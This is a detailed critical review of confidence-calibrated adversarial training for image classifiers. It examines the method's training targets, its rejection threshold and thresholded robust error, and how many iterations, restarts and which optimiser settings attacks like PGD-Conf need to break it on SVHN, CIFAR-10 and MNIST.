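A change of 0.003, about three quarters of one brightness level out of 255, already lowers the target for the correct class from 1 to 0.41. Halfway to the limit, the target is almost uniform across classes. The steep fall is deliberate, because a target that is nearly constant over most of the ball should be easier for the network to extrapolate past the limit.

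These targets penalise the network even for a confident correct answer. Suppose an altered image lies at the limit, and the network gives the correct class 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other nine. The loss would be 0.11 under adversarial training, but it is 4.06 under CCAT, where the lowest possible loss is 2.30, reached by giving every class 0.1. The target at the limit treats all classes equally, so that part of the loss penalises ranking a wrong class slightly above the right one no more than the reverse. The network has to learn to classify from the clean half of the batch. Label smoothing, a common training technique, also mixes the correct label with equal probabilities, but it uses the same mixture for every image, whatever its distance from the original.

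For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Stutz and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a network with 4.3 million weights, for 200 epochs with 40 attack steps per altered image. After each step, the attack runs the network again and undoes the step if the objective has not improved. Training this way takes about thirty times as many passes through the network as ordinary training. AT-50% used the same number of steps and the same check, so CCAT's results did not come from extra computation during training.

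On CIFAR-10, the error under PGD-Conf fell from 72.4% at ρ = 1 to 63.0% at ρ = 10 and then stopped falling. SVHN showed no clear trend, with errors of 43.0% at ρ = 1, 32.8% at 6, 42.3% at 8 and 38.5% at 10. The values for ρ = 10 reappear in the final results for the same attack, so the comparison of ρ values seems to have used the test images, which may make CCAT look slightly better than it is.

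### The 99% TPR threshold

A high threshold can make any classifier look robust, since a classifier that rejects everything makes no errors. Stutz and colleagues therefore choose τ to limit how many clean images the classifier rejects. They count correctly classified clean images as positives and require a true positive rate (TPR) of 99%, so the classifier may reject at most 1% of these images. They set τ on 1,000 test images that they exclude from the rest of the evaluation. If a classifier labels 900 of these correctly, it may reject nine, and τ is the tenth-lowest confidence among the 900.

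No altered image enters this calculation, so τ does not depend on the attack. Each network gets its own threshold:

| Network | τ on SVHN | τ on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| AT-50% | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| AT-100% | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| CCAT | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Adversarially trained networks are underconfident, which could handicap them under this rule. For AT-50% on SVHN the handicap is negligible, because its threshold is almost the same as CCAT's. Their results there differ because AT-50% usually stays highly confident on altered images, while CCAT usually does not. AT-100% has a much lower threshold, so the handicap could matter more for it. On CIFAR-10 even CCAT's threshold is low, and an attacker only needs to make the network assign 40% of the probability to a wrong class.

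Relaxing the requirement to let the classifier reject 5% of the clean images it gets right lowers CCAT's error only slightly. Under the attack used in training, the error falls from 39.1% to 36.5% on SVHN and from 68.4% to 66.0% on CIFAR-10. Stutz and colleagues consider that gain too small to justify the extra rejections.

### Thresholded robust error

Ordinary robust error counts every wrong label, including those that the classifier would have withheld. The thresholded version counts only the labels that it gives. With c for the confidence, the definition is:

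RErr(τ) = Σₙ max over allowed δ with c(xₙ + δ) ≥ τ of 1[ f(xₙ + δ) ≠ yₙ ] / Σₙ max over allowed δ of 1[ c(xₙ + δ) ≥ τ ]

The numerator counts the test images for which the attacker can produce a wrong label that passes the threshold. The denominator counts the images with at least one permitted version, altered or not, that passes. With τ = 0 everything passes, and the formula becomes ordinary robust error. In practice the evaluators check two versions of each image, the original and the highest-confidence altered copy that any attack found.

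Suppose τ is 0.6 and there are ten test images:

| Images | Original | Altered copy | Errors counted | Images counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong, confidence 0.8 | wrong, 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | right, 0.9 | wrong, 0.7 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | right, 0.9 | wrong, 0.3 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | right, 0.5 | wrong, 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The thresholded robust error is 4/9, or 44%. The ordinary robust error is 100%, since every image has a mislabelled copy.

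The five images in the third row matter most for CCAT. The attacker changed the predicted label of each one, but the classifier rejected them all, and the measure does not count a rejection as an error. For every CIFAR-10 test image, PGD-CE found a perturbed copy that the CCAT network misclassified, yet the thresholded error was only 9.8%, about one point above the 8.7% that the supplementary results give for clean images.

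This way of counting suits a system that can pass a rejected image to a person, but not one where an attacker gains when an image is rejected, such as a car camera that has to recognise a stop sign. Rejections may also be easy to cause. If the SVHN network matched its training targets exactly, an adversarial change of 0.003 would lower its confidence to 0.41, below its rejection threshold of 0.60.

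### Accuracy on clean images

Stutz and colleagues prove that CCAT can reach zero error on the two-point problem from the last section, where both forms of adversarial training have an error of 40%. In that problem, class A lies at 0 with 60% of the data, and class B lies at ε with the other 40%.

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training sets λ to 0 at distance ε, so it labels the altered copies with equal probabilities for both classes, whereas adversarial training labels them with the wrong class. At ε, the clean images contribute 0.4 to class B, and the altered copies of 0 contribute 0.3 to each class. The network therefore learns to predict B with a probability of 0.7, which is correct. At 0, the clean images contribute 0.6 to class A, and the altered copies of ε contribute 0.2 to each class, so the network correctly predicts A with a probability of 0.8.

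The proof covers other choices of λ as well. If p₀ is the share of the data at 0, CCAT classifies both points correctly whenever

λ(ε) < min( p₀/(1 − p₀), (1 − p₀)/p₀ )

For p₀ = 0.6, the upper bound on λ is 0.67. With a larger λ, the altered copies of 0 would outweigh the clean images at ε.

Stutz and colleagues present this as a problem in which CCAT achieves both accuracy and robustness, but they prove only accuracy. The 99% rule forces τ down to 0.7 or below, because 40% of the clean data have a confidence of exactly 0.7. An attacker can then move 0 to ε and get label B with confidence 0.7, or move ε to 0 and get label A with confidence 0.8. Both pass the threshold, so the thresholded robust error is 100%. One could reasonably object that an input moved from 0 to ε has truly become a member of class B, so label B is not an error, but this also means that the example can't show CCAT to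 be robust.

On real images, CCAT does lose less accuracy. Its clean error on CIFAR-10, without a threshold, was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for AT-50%, 19.4% for AT-100% and 8.3% for ordinary training. On SVHN it was 2.9%, lower than the 3.6% of ordinary training. The two-point problem is not the likeliest explanation, since real classes rarely overlap at this limit. It is more likely that CCAT gives the network an easier task, because it requires the correct class only very close to the original image.

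Stutz and colleagues also report that, with the threshold, CCAT's clean error is no higher than ordinary training's on any dataset. On CIFAR-10, where ordinary training has an error of 7.4%, this holds for the 6.7% reported for CCAT in the main results but not for the 8.7% in the supplementary results.

### Robustness by threat model

The evaluation covers the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. For each threat model, Stutz and colleagues ran white-box and black-box attacks, most of which maximised confidence in a wrong class, and kept the most confident adversarial example for each image. All three networks in the SVHN table had the same architecture, and the only attacks used to train them were L∞ attacks with ε = 0.03.

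| Attack on SVHN | AT-50% | AT-100% | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ ≤ 0.03 (seen in training) | 56.0% | 48.3% | 39.1% |
| L∞ ≤ 0.06 | 88.4% | 87.1% | 53.1% |
| L2 ≤ 2 | 99.4% | 99.5% | 29.0% |
| L1 ≤ 24 | 99.5% | 99.8% | 31.7% |
| L0 ≤ 10 | 73.6% | 89.4% | 3.5% |
| any change to a border three pixels wide | 33.6% | 26.0% | 3.7% |

CCAT has the lowest thresholded robust error in every row, including the row for the attack used to train all three networks. Adversarial training gives almost no robustness under the L2 and L1 limits.

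The results on CIFAR-10 are less favourable to CCAT. The next table also includes the public TRADES network, which has about 46 million weights, more than ten times as many as the networks Stutz and colleagues trained.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | AT-50% | AT-100% | CCAT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ ≤ 0.03 (seen in training) | 62.7% | 59.9% | 68.4% | 43.5% |
| L∞ ≤ 0.06 | 93.7% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 81.0% |
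| L2 ≤ 2 | 98.4% | 98.3% | 52.2% | 70.9% |
| L1 ≤ 24 | 98.4% | 98.0% | 58.8% | 96.9% |
| L0 ≤ 10 | 74.4% | 72.3% | 23.0% | 36.9% |
| any change to a border three pixels wide | 78.7% | 79.6% | 66.1% | 72.1% |

Under the attack seen in training, CCAT does worse than both forms of adversarial training and much worse than TRADES. Network size explains part of the gap with TRADES but not the gap with AT-50%, which has the same architecture and the same mixture of clean and altered images as CCAT. CCAT's higher clean accuracy hides some of the gap. If we count only images that the classifier gets right before the attack and wrong, with enough confidence, after it, the rates are 59.9% for CCAT and 47.6% for AT-50%. Doubling the L∞ limit leaves every network with little robustness, so on CIFAR-10 low confidence does not carry over to larger changes of the same type.

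On MNIST, where the training limit is larger (0.3), CCAT has an error of 7.4% under the seen attack, compared with 1.7% for AT-50%. When the limit rises to 0.4, AT-50% fails on every image and CCAT on 11.9%. This is the clearest case of CCAT's low confidence on adversarial images extending past the training limit.

The L2 errors reported for CCAT must be too low. Every change within the L∞ limit of 0.03 is also within the L2 limit of 2, so the L2 error should be at least about as high as the L∞ error. Instead it is lower, at 29.0% compared with 39.1% on SVHN and 52.2% compared with 68.4% on CIFAR-10. The denominator of the thresholded error can explain only a few points of these gaps, so the L2 attacks must have missed some adversarial examples that the L∞ attacks found. For adversarial training and TRADES, the L2 errors are higher than the L∞ errors, as expected. After allowing for the denominator,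 CCAT's true L2 error is at least about 38% on SVHN and 61% on CIFAR-10. These values are far below the 98% to 99% of AT-50%, but they are only lower bounds, and the missed examples suggest that the L2 attacks were poorly suited to CCAT.

A real attacker can also choose among threat models. Stutz and colleagues therefore calculated the error when an image counts as misclassified if any attack not seen in training succeeds. CCAT's error was 23.9% on MNIST, 61.1% on SVHN and 94.8% on CIFAR-10, while AT-50%'s was above 99% on all three. A CIFAR-10 network trained on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks together had an error of 94.1%, slightly lower than CCAT's. Without the larger L∞ attack, the error on CIFAR-10 was 77.6% for CCAT and 93.5% for the jointly trained network.

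The AT-50% and AT-100% baselines may have been weaker than they could have been. Training lasted a fixed number of epochs, and its description doesn't mention early stopping, which Rice and colleagues found to matter a lot for adversarial training. Early stopping could have improved both baselines, though these results don't show whether it would also have helped CCAT. A larger public network from Mądry's group had an error of 45.1% on CIFAR-10 under the seen attack, about 15 points lower than that of the AT-100% network in the table.

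Stutz and colleagues also tested two methods that detect adversarial examples from statistics of the network's internal features. Although these methods faced only PGD-CE and PGD-Conf, the better one on SVHN had an error of 73.0% under the seen attack, and both had errors above 94% on CIFAR-10. Neither was trained against an attack that tried to evade detection. CCAT trains against such an attack in every batch, which probably explains much of its advantage.

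### Noise and corrupted images

*Understanding and Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Stutz, 2022) treats CCAT as a way to estimate uncertainty, which should help a network reject corrupted images and inputs unlike its training data, as well as adversarial ones. The original experiments included an attack that started from random noise and altered it within the usual limit to make the network assign high confidence to some class. On CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded in 75.0% of cases against AT-50% and 83.3% against ordinary training, but never against CCAT.

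CCAT also had the lowest error on CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise and similar defects, averaging 8.5%, compared with 12.3% for ordinary training and 16.2% for AT-50%. However, CCAT rejected every image with certain types of noise, which the evaluation recorded as 0% error. Adversarial training classified some of those images and got about 15% of them wrong. It would therefore give a user more correct labels for images with these types of noise, despite its higher recorded error.

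### Results without the threshold

Stutz and colleagues' supplementary results include each network's error when it must classify every image. The table compares these errors with the errors under confidence thresholding, for all L∞ attacks combined at the perturbation limit used in training.

| Network | SVHN, no threshold | SVHN, threshold | CIFAR-10, no threshold | CIFAR-10, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
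| AT-50% | 57.3% | 56.0% | 62.7% | 62.7% |
| AT-100% | 48.4% | 48.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| CCAT | 97.8% | 39.1% | 96.7% | 68.4% |

Without the confidence threshold, PGD-Conf alone gives CCAT errors of 91.0% and 95.0%. The reject option makes almost no difference to adversarial training, but CCAT has hardly any robustness without it, because its training targets do not require the network to rank the correct class highest once an image has changed by more than a small amount.

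Which method is better therefore depends on how much a rejection matters to the user. If a rejection is harmless, CCAT is better on SVHN and slightly worse on CIFAR-10 under the attack seen in training. If the user needs the correct label, adversarial training is better on SVHN. Without a threshold, it fails on 57.3% of the images under attack, while CCAT gives a wrong answer or none on about 98%.

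The table also shows how much CCAT's result depends on the quality of the attack. When an attack on adversarial training fails, it has usually found no altered copy with a wrong label. Against CCAT, the attack found such a copy for nearly every image, and in most of the SVHN cases only low confidence kept it from counting. A better attack therefore only has to find a permitted change that raises the confidence in some wrong class above 0.60 on SVHN or 0.40 on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, even the reported 39.1% took many restarts to reach.

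## Did the original experiments find it harder to attack than adversarial training?

CCAT was harder to attack than adversarial training on all three datasets that Stutz and colleagues used. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, one long run of a good attack found most of the errors in AT-50% that the full series of attacks found. Against CCAT, the same run found about 60% of the errors that the full series found, and shorter or simpler runs found far fewer. On CIFAR-10, however, CCAT was slightly less robust than AT-50% against the full series.

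A stronger attack here is one that searches better within a given limit on the size of the change to the input. An early version of the paper, *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training and Detection* (2019), instead uses "stronger attacks" to mean larger changes or other threat models. Most of the tests below keep to the limit used in training, which is an L∞ distance of 0.03 on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST.

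### How PGD-Conf works

Each iteration of PGD-Conf is designed to raise the network's confidence in whichever wrong class currently has the highest probability. One run under an L∞ limit goes as follows.

1. Start at the original image (zero initialisation) or at a random point near it.
2. Run the network forward and backward to get the gradient of the leading wrong class's confidence, and keep only the signs.
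3. Mix these signs with the direction used before, in the proportion of 10% new to 90% old. This is momentum, which stops a single odd gradient from turning the search around.
4. Try a step of size γ in the mixed direction, and project the result back into the allowed region.
5. Run the network forward at the new point. If the leading wrong class has at least as much confidence as before, keep the step. If it has less, return to the previous point and divide γ by 1.1. This is backtracking.
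6. Repeat from the second step for a fixed number of iterations, then return the best point found along the way.

PGD normally starts by drawing each of the 3,072 changes uniformly between −ε and ε, and with so many numbers the largest change is almost always close to ε. Stutz and colleagues instead drew a random direction and scaled it so that the largest change was equally likely to have any size from 0 to ε, so some of their starts were much closer to the image than usual.

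For runs of 1,000 iterations, the original experiments used a step size γ of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level. Momentum starts from zero, so the first steps are even smaller. Even if every gradient sign stayed the same and the check never rejected a step, a run that began at the original image would need 39 iterations to reach the limit of 0.03. Each rejection slows the run further by reducing γ, which never rises again. After 24 rejections, γ is about a tenth of its original size.

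Stutz and colleagues contrast PGD-Conf with the method in *Evaluation methodology for attacks against confidence thresholding models* (Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot, 2019), which runs a separate targeted attack towards each wrong class and keeps the most confident result. With ten classes, that takes nine runs. PGD-Conf makes one untargeted run and, at each iteration, pushes towards whichever wrong class currently has the highest confidence. This takes less computation, but the attack can settle on a class other than the one that would have given the most confident result.

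Suppose the threshold is 0.40 and the image shows a cat. Dog is slightly ahead of deer among the wrong classes, but climbing from this point can raise the confidence for dog only to 0.35, while climbing towards deer would reach 0.70. PGD-Conf climbs towards dog and stops at 0.35, where the classifier rejects the image. It can't go back down and try deer, because backtracking discards any step that lowers the leading confidence. An attack targeting deer would succeed. Restarts may lead PGD-Conf towards deer by luck, but nine targeted runs would have taken less compute than the eleven runs that Stutz and colleagues gave it.

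### The seven attacks and their cost

For the L∞ tests, Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks on each image.

| Attack | Access | Iterations per run | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-CE | white-box | 200 | 50, all from random starts |
| PGD-Conf | white-box | 1,000 | 11, one of them from the original image |
| Query-Limited, which estimates the gradient from outputs | black-box | 1,000 | 11, one of them from the original image |
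| Simple, which changes individual pixels by ε | black-box | 1,000 | 10 |
| Square, a random search | black-box | 5,000 | 1 |
| Geometry | black-box | 1,000 | 1 |
| random sampling | black-box | – | 5,000 samples |

That makes 84 runs, excluding the random samples. The two white-box attacks, PGD-CE and PGD-Conf, ran for 10,000 and 11,000 iterations. Backtracking adds a forward pass to each iteration, making three passes instead of the usual two, so the attacks used about 30,000 and 33,000 passes per image.

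The supplementary results list the thresholded robust error that each group of attacks caused. The totals are slightly lower than in the main results, for instance 38.5% instead of 39.1% for CCAT on SVHN.

| Attacks | SVHN, AT-50% | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, AT-50% | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-CE, 50 runs | 43.2% | 2.6% | 61.4% | 9.8% |
| PGD-Conf, 11 runs | 54.9% | 38.5% | 60.9% | 63.0% |
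| all black-box attacks | 30.8% | 6.4% | 56.9% | 49.3% |
| all attacks | 55.6% | 38.5% | 62.3% | 67.9% |

PGD-CE failed against CCAT on SVHN. It found a mislabelled copy for 94.9% of the images, but the threshold rejected the copy whenever the network had classified the original correctly. The remaining 2.6% error comes from clean images that the network already misclassifies with enough confidence to pass. Much of this failure comes from the objective, which rewards lowering confidence in the correct class rather than raising it in a wrong one. But PGD-CE also used a step size fifty times larger, ran for less time and never started from the original image, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the objective.

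On SVHN, the eleven PGD-Conf runs account for CCAT's entire error. The other 73 runs and the 5,000 random samples did not measurably increase it, so the strength of that evaluation depends on PGD-Conf alone.

### More iterations

Stutz and colleagues removed or varied parts of PGD-Conf one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The next table shows the error after a single run from the original image, with momentum and backtracking.

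| Iterations | SVHN, AT-50% | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, AT-50% | CIFAR-10, CCAT | MNIST, AT-50% | MNIST, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 38.4% | 4.0% | 60.9% | 14.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 46.2% | 5.0% | 60.8% | 16.2% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 49.9% | 22.8% | 60.8% | 40.2% | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| 2,000 | 50.1% | 23.3% | 60.8% | 41.3% | 0.3% | 4.6% |

On each dataset, CCAT's error rises steeply between 200 and 1,000 iterations. On SVHN it more than quadruples. Since 2.6 points of that error occur even without an attack, the part caused by the attack grows from about 2 points to about 20. For AT-50%, the extra 800 iterations add 3.7 points on SVHN and nothing on the other two datasets.

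On SVHN, attacking CCAT took 25 times as much computation as attacking AT-50% and found a smaller share of the worst-case errors. Against AT-50%, 40 iterations (120 passes) were enough to reach 69% of the worst-case error of 56.0%. Against CCAT, the attack needed 1,000 iterations (3,000 passes) to reach 58% of the worst-case error of 39.1%.

But adversarial training can also take many iterations to attack. AT-50%'s error on SVHN rose by almost 12 points between 40 and 2,000 iterations, so an evaluator who stopped at 40 would have overstated its robustness. CIFAR-10 and MNIST were the only datasets on which 40 iterations found as many errors as a single PGD-Conf run could.

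CCAT also had an advantage in the short runs because it was trained against a 40-step version of PGD-Conf in every batch, whereas AT-50% was trained against PGD-CE. Stutz and colleagues controlled for this with a network that had ordinary adversarial training but used PGD-Conf to generate its training examples. Its errors on SVHN were 27.4%, 40.5%, 46.9% and 47.3% at the four run lengths. At 40 iterations its error was 11 points lower than AT-50%'s, but at 2,000 it was less than 3 points lower. Training against the attack used in the test therefore improves a network's results more in short runs than in long ones.

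Familiarity accounts for only part of CCAT's result. After 200 iterations, the attack had reached 86% of its final error against the control network but only 21% against CCAT. On CIFAR-10, familiarity explains none of the result, because the control network behaved just like AT-50%, with an error of about 60% at every run length.

CCAT's error hardly changed between 1,000 and 2,000 iterations, but results from other starting points show that the attack had missed many adversarial examples. The run may have levelled off because it stalled. The backtracking rule never increases the step size γ, which is less than a ten-thousandth of its original value after 100 rejections.

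### More restarts

On SVHN, Stutz and colleagues ranked all 84 runs by the error each caused. They compared the run that caused the most error with the worst case, which counts an image as an error if any run succeeded on it.

| | AT-50% | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| worst case over all runs | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| best single run | 52.1% | 23.6% |
| next four runs | 52.0%, 51.9%, 51.6%, 51.4% | 13.7%, 13.6%, 12.6%, 12.5% |

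The best single run against AT-50% reached 93% of the worst case, and the best against CCAT reached 60%. An attacker limited to one run, even the best one, would miss about 7% of the known errors in AT-50% and 40% of those in CCAT. Stutz and colleagues conclude that CCAT is "more difficult to 'crack'".

The best run against CCAT was the PGD-Conf run from the original image. The next four best runs must be PGD-Conf runs from random starts, because no other group of attacks caused an error above 6.4%, even with all its runs combined. None of these four did well alone, but together with the remaining random starts they raised the error by about 15 points, so the random starts must have succeeded on many images where the run from the original image failed. Against AT-50%, the runs largely succeeded on the same images.

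In the same experiments on CIFAR-10, CCAT's error was 40.2% after a single PGD-Conf run from the original image and 63.0% after all eleven runs combined. AT-50%'s error barely changed, from 60.8% to 60.9%. On MNIST, the extra runs raised CCAT's error from 4.6% to 7.1% and left AT-50%'s at 0.4%. But PGD-CE and the black-box attacks found errors in AT-50% that PGD-Conf had missed, bringing AT-50%'s total error to 1.0%. So even for AT-50%, one PGD-Conf run found less than half of the errors on MNIST, though those errors amount to only about ten images.

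These results support the claim that CCAT needs more restarts, but they also make its final error less trustworthy than AT-50%'s. If new starts keep finding new errors, eleven may be too few. Suppose a random start has a 10% chance of succeeding on a particular image. Ten starts will then succeed at least once 65% of the time, and it takes 29 to reach 95%. Real images differ in how often a start succeeds, so this calculation is only an illustration. A plot of the error against the number of restarts would have shown whether the error was still rising at eleven, but Stutz and colleagues report only the totals. CCAT's 39.1% is a lower bound that more runs might well raise, whereas most of AT-50%'s 56.0% appeared in the first run.

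A short evaluation on CIFAR-10 is misleading, because CCAT's apparent advantage over AT-50% disappears when the attack runs longer. With one run of 200 iterations, CCAT has an error of 16.2% and AT-50% has 60.8%. With eleven runs of 1,000 iterations, the errors are 63.0% and 60.9%. With all attacks, CCAT is about 6 points worse.

### A better optimiser

Stutz and colleagues call backtracking essential for attacking CCAT. Backtracking adds a forward pass to each iteration, so for a fair comparison they gave attacks without it 300 iterations for every 200 with it. Each attack in the next table used 600 passes and started from the original image.

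| Optimiser | SVHN, AT-50% | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, AT-50% | CIFAR-10, CCAT | MNIST, AT-50% | MNIST, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| momentum and backtracking | 46.2% | 5.0% | 60.8% | 16.2% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| momentum only | 38.1% | 2.6% | 60.9% | 7.2% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| neither | 30.8% | 2.6% | 57.6% | 7.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Without backtracking, CCAT's error on SVHN is 2.6%, the level that remains when no attack succeeds. Its 7.2% error on CIFAR-10 is probably also that level, since it was the same with and without momentum and after 60 or 300 iterations. The simpler attacks seem never to have succeeded against CCAT on these two datasets, but they succeeded on a large share of images against adversarial training.

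Backtracking strengthens the attack less than the discussion by Stutz and colleagues suggests. They compare the error without backtracking to the 23.3% reached with it, but the latter used 2,000 iterations and much longer runs. With equal computation, backtracking raised the error on SVHN from 2.6% to 5.0% for CCAT and from 38.1% to 46.2% for AT-50%, a larger increase in percentage points. Most of CCAT's rise to 23.3% came from running the improved attack for longer.

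These results don't show whether a long run without backtracking would have worked. A run with 1,000 iterations and backtracking takes as much computation as one with 1,500 iterations and no backtracking, but the longest run without backtracking in the comparison had 300. Stutz and colleagues also didn't compare backtracking with simpler ways of choosing the step size, such as reducing it on a fixed schedule. An attack without backtracking may have failed only because its steps were too large. Their separate plot of the attack's progress is consistent with this. Confidence in wrong classes oscillated without backtracking or momentum and climbed more steadily with both, but the plot covers only five SVHN images and 40 iterations.

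The starting point mattered more than any other detail of the attack on SVHN. With 2,000 iterations, momentum and backtracking, CCAT's error was 23.3% when the attack started from the original image and 5.2% when it started from a random point. The difference was smaller on CIFAR-10 (41.3% and 34.9%) and on MNIST (4.6% and 3.7%). Against AT-50%, random starts worked slightly better on all three datasets. Starting from the original image is easy and takes no extra computation, but most implementations of PGD start at random, so an evaluator who used one unchanged would have missed most of these errors on SVHN. This makes CCAT easier to misjudge, but it doesn't make the attack harder for someone who knows to start from the original image.

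The 5.2% is also hard to reconcile with the ranking of single runs, in which at least four 1,000-iteration runs from random starts caused errors of 12.5% or more. A gap that large on 1,000 images is unlikely to be due to chance. Some setting probably differed between the two experiments, so it is uncertain exactly how much a random start weakens the attack.

### How strong were the attacks?

All these comparisons measure how hard CCAT is to attack with PGD-Conf. They would say the same about attackers in general only if PGD-Conf were close to the best available attack, and on CIFAR-10 it wasn't. At the training limit of 0.03, the black-box attacks raised CCAT's error by about 5 points beyond what PGD-Conf had found. At twice that limit, they did better than PGD-Conf outright:

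| Attack on CIFAR-10, L∞ ≤ 0.06 | AT-50% | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-Conf | 92.1% | 72.6% |
| all black-box attacks | 87.1% | 87.4% |
| all attacks | 93.6% | 92.3% |

As with thermometer encoding, when a gradient-based attack does worse than black-box attacks, the gradients may be misleading. PGD-Conf failed against the confidence-calibrated defence on about a fifth of the images for which at least one attack succeeded, whereas it missed very few against AT-50%.

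The black-box attacks also had weaknesses. At each iteration, Query-Limited estimated the gradient from 50 noisy copies of the image. This took roughly 550,000 evaluations of the network per image in total, far more computation than PGD-Conf needed. Yet the noise had a standard deviation at least three times the permitted change of 0.03, so the estimates mostly reflected the network's behaviour outside the region the attack was searching.

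Stutz and colleagues designed PGD-Conf themselves, and defenders have little incentive to break their own defence. However, they attacked CCAT much harder than was usual, adapted nearly all the attacks to maximise confidence, and published the code and trained networks so that others could try to break it. CCAT would have looked much better without their extra iterations and restarts. But an attack with 1,000 iterations can still have the wrong design, and the targeted runs that Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot had used were an obvious addition.

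The experiments were also small, with tiny images, ten classes and small networks. With only 1,000 images attacked per dataset, sampling alone gives an error near 39% a margin of about 3 percentage points either way. Differences between trained networks may matter more. On SVHN, raising ρ from 6 to 8 increased the error under PGD-Conf by almost 10 points, even though higher values of ρ usually gave lower errors. Either such networks differ a good deal in robustness or PGD-Conf works much better on some than on others. Repeated training with the same settings would have helped to show which. The sharp rise between 200 and 1,000 iterations appeared on all three datasets, so it is unlikely to be specific to one network. The figure of 60% for the best single run is less certain, because the ranking covers one CCAT network on one dataset.

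## Why does the attack on a confidence-calibrated network need more steps and a better optimiser?

The attack probably needs more steps and a better optimiser because the function it has to climb is nearly flat over most of the ε-ball. CCAT trains the network to give every class a low and nearly constant probability there, so an attack that starts in that region has little slope to lead it to the places where a wrong class has high confidence. An adversarially trained network usually has a slope that a simple attack can follow. Stutz and colleagues supply part of this explanation, and the rest is inference from their training method and results.

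### The shape of the objective

PGD-Conf tries to maximise g, the highest probability that the network assigns to any wrong class. At the original image, g is usually close to 0. CCAT's training target for each wrong class rises most of the way to 0.1 close to the image and hardly changes over the outer half of the ball. If a network matched these targets exactly, g would never exceed 0.1 and no attack could pass the threshold. Attacks succeed only where the network departs from its targets and g rises above the surrounding level of about 0.1.

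The targets of adversarial training are also flat, with a probability of 1 for the correct class throughout the ball. The two kinds of network seem to miss their targets in different ways. Against the networks of Mądry's group, almost any starting point led PGD to a similar loss, as one would expect if confidence in the correct class declines steadily towards a class boundary. Against CCAT, different starting points succeeded on different images.

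Stutz and colleagues plotted the class probabilities along the directions an attack takes and concluded that the objective "becomes more complex compared to AT", so attacks on CCAT need momentum, backtracking and more iterations. The picture of the objective as a plain with narrow peaks is an inference rather than their own description, but their results support it. For example, their attack that started from random noise never found a confident prediction in the CCAT network, which suggests that the plain extends far from real images.

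The peaks take up little of the ball, but at least two thirds of the CIFAR-10 test images have one.

Training may also make the remaining peaks harder to find. The attack used in CCAT's training takes 40 steps of size 0.005, starting sometimes from the original image and sometimes from a random point. When the attack finds a peak, the next weight update lowers that peak. The remaining peaks are therefore mostly ones this attack misses, and finding them may take smaller steps or a longer search. The attack used for testing took 1,000 steps of size 0.001. This effect can't be the whole explanation, because the network given ordinary adversarial training with PGD-Conf remained much easier to attack than CCAT.

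### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an attacker can change an image in only one direction, by up to 30 units. One unit is 0.001 on the brightness scale, so the limit is the usual 0.03. The classifier rejects any image it classifies with confidence below 0.60.

In the adversarially trained network, confidence in the wrong class rises steadily from 0.20 at the original image to 0.65 at the limit. In the CCAT network it behaves as follows:

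- from 0 to 5 units, it rises from 0.02 to a peak of 0.72
- from 5 to 9 units, it falls to 0.10
- from 9 to 30 units, it rises very slowly, by 0.001 per unit, to 0.12

The table shows the results of an attack that follows the sign of the gradient from two starting points. With backtracking, if a step lowers the confidence, the attack undoes it and halves the step size.

| Start | Step size | Adversarially trained network | CCAT network | Highest confidence against CCAT |
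|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | passes after 4 steps | jumps between 0 and 8 forever | 0.26, rejected |
| 0 | 1 | passes after 27 steps | climbs to 5 | 0.72, passes after 5 steps |
| 0 | 8, with backtracking | passes after 4 steps | tries 8, 0, 4, 8, 6 and 5 | 0.72, passes after 6 tries |
| 20 | 8 | passes after 1 step | moves to 28, then 30 | 0.12, rejected |
| 20 | 1 | passes after 7 steps | moves slowly to 30 | 0.12, rejected |

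Every version of the attack works against the adversarially trained network, and large steps are faster. Against CCAT, the result depends on the starting point and the step size. Large steps from the original image jump over the peak. When the attack starts at 20 units, it follows the slight slope away from the peak, and backtracking doesn't help because every step is a small improvement.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a weak gradient doesn't shorten its steps. But where the attack's objective is nearly flat, the gradient may point in any direction, including away from the peak.

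With a step size of 1, a random start between 0 and 30 succeeds if it lands below 9, which happens 30% of the time. The odds can fall quickly as the number of dimensions grows, and real images have thousands. If a peak took up 30% of the range in each of ten independent directions, a random point would land on it about six times in a million.

### Why the starting point and the optimiser matter

The peak in the example is near the original image. This fits the SVHN results, where a single run from the original image found several times as many errors as one from a random point. Stutz and colleagues report that the original image is an effective starting point but don't explain why. A plausible reason is that the training targets change fastest close to the image, so the gradient is more informative there than on the flat plain. But random starts also found many errors that the run from the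 original image missed, especially on CIFAR-10, so many peaks must be elsewhere.

Stutz and colleagues do give a reason for backtracking, which is that it prevents the attack from oscillating. The example shows how the attack can oscillate on a narrow peak, and also that small fixed steps can work equally well, at least in one dimension. With backtracking, the attacker doesn't have to know the width of the peak in advance.

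Momentum should help for a similar reason. If the gradient sign for one input number flips at every step, the old and new contributions nearly cancel, and the number moves by only about 5% of the full step size. If the sign stays the same, the movement approaches the full step size. Momentum should therefore filter out small ripples on the plain, but on its own it made no measurable difference against CCAT on SVHN or CIFAR-10.

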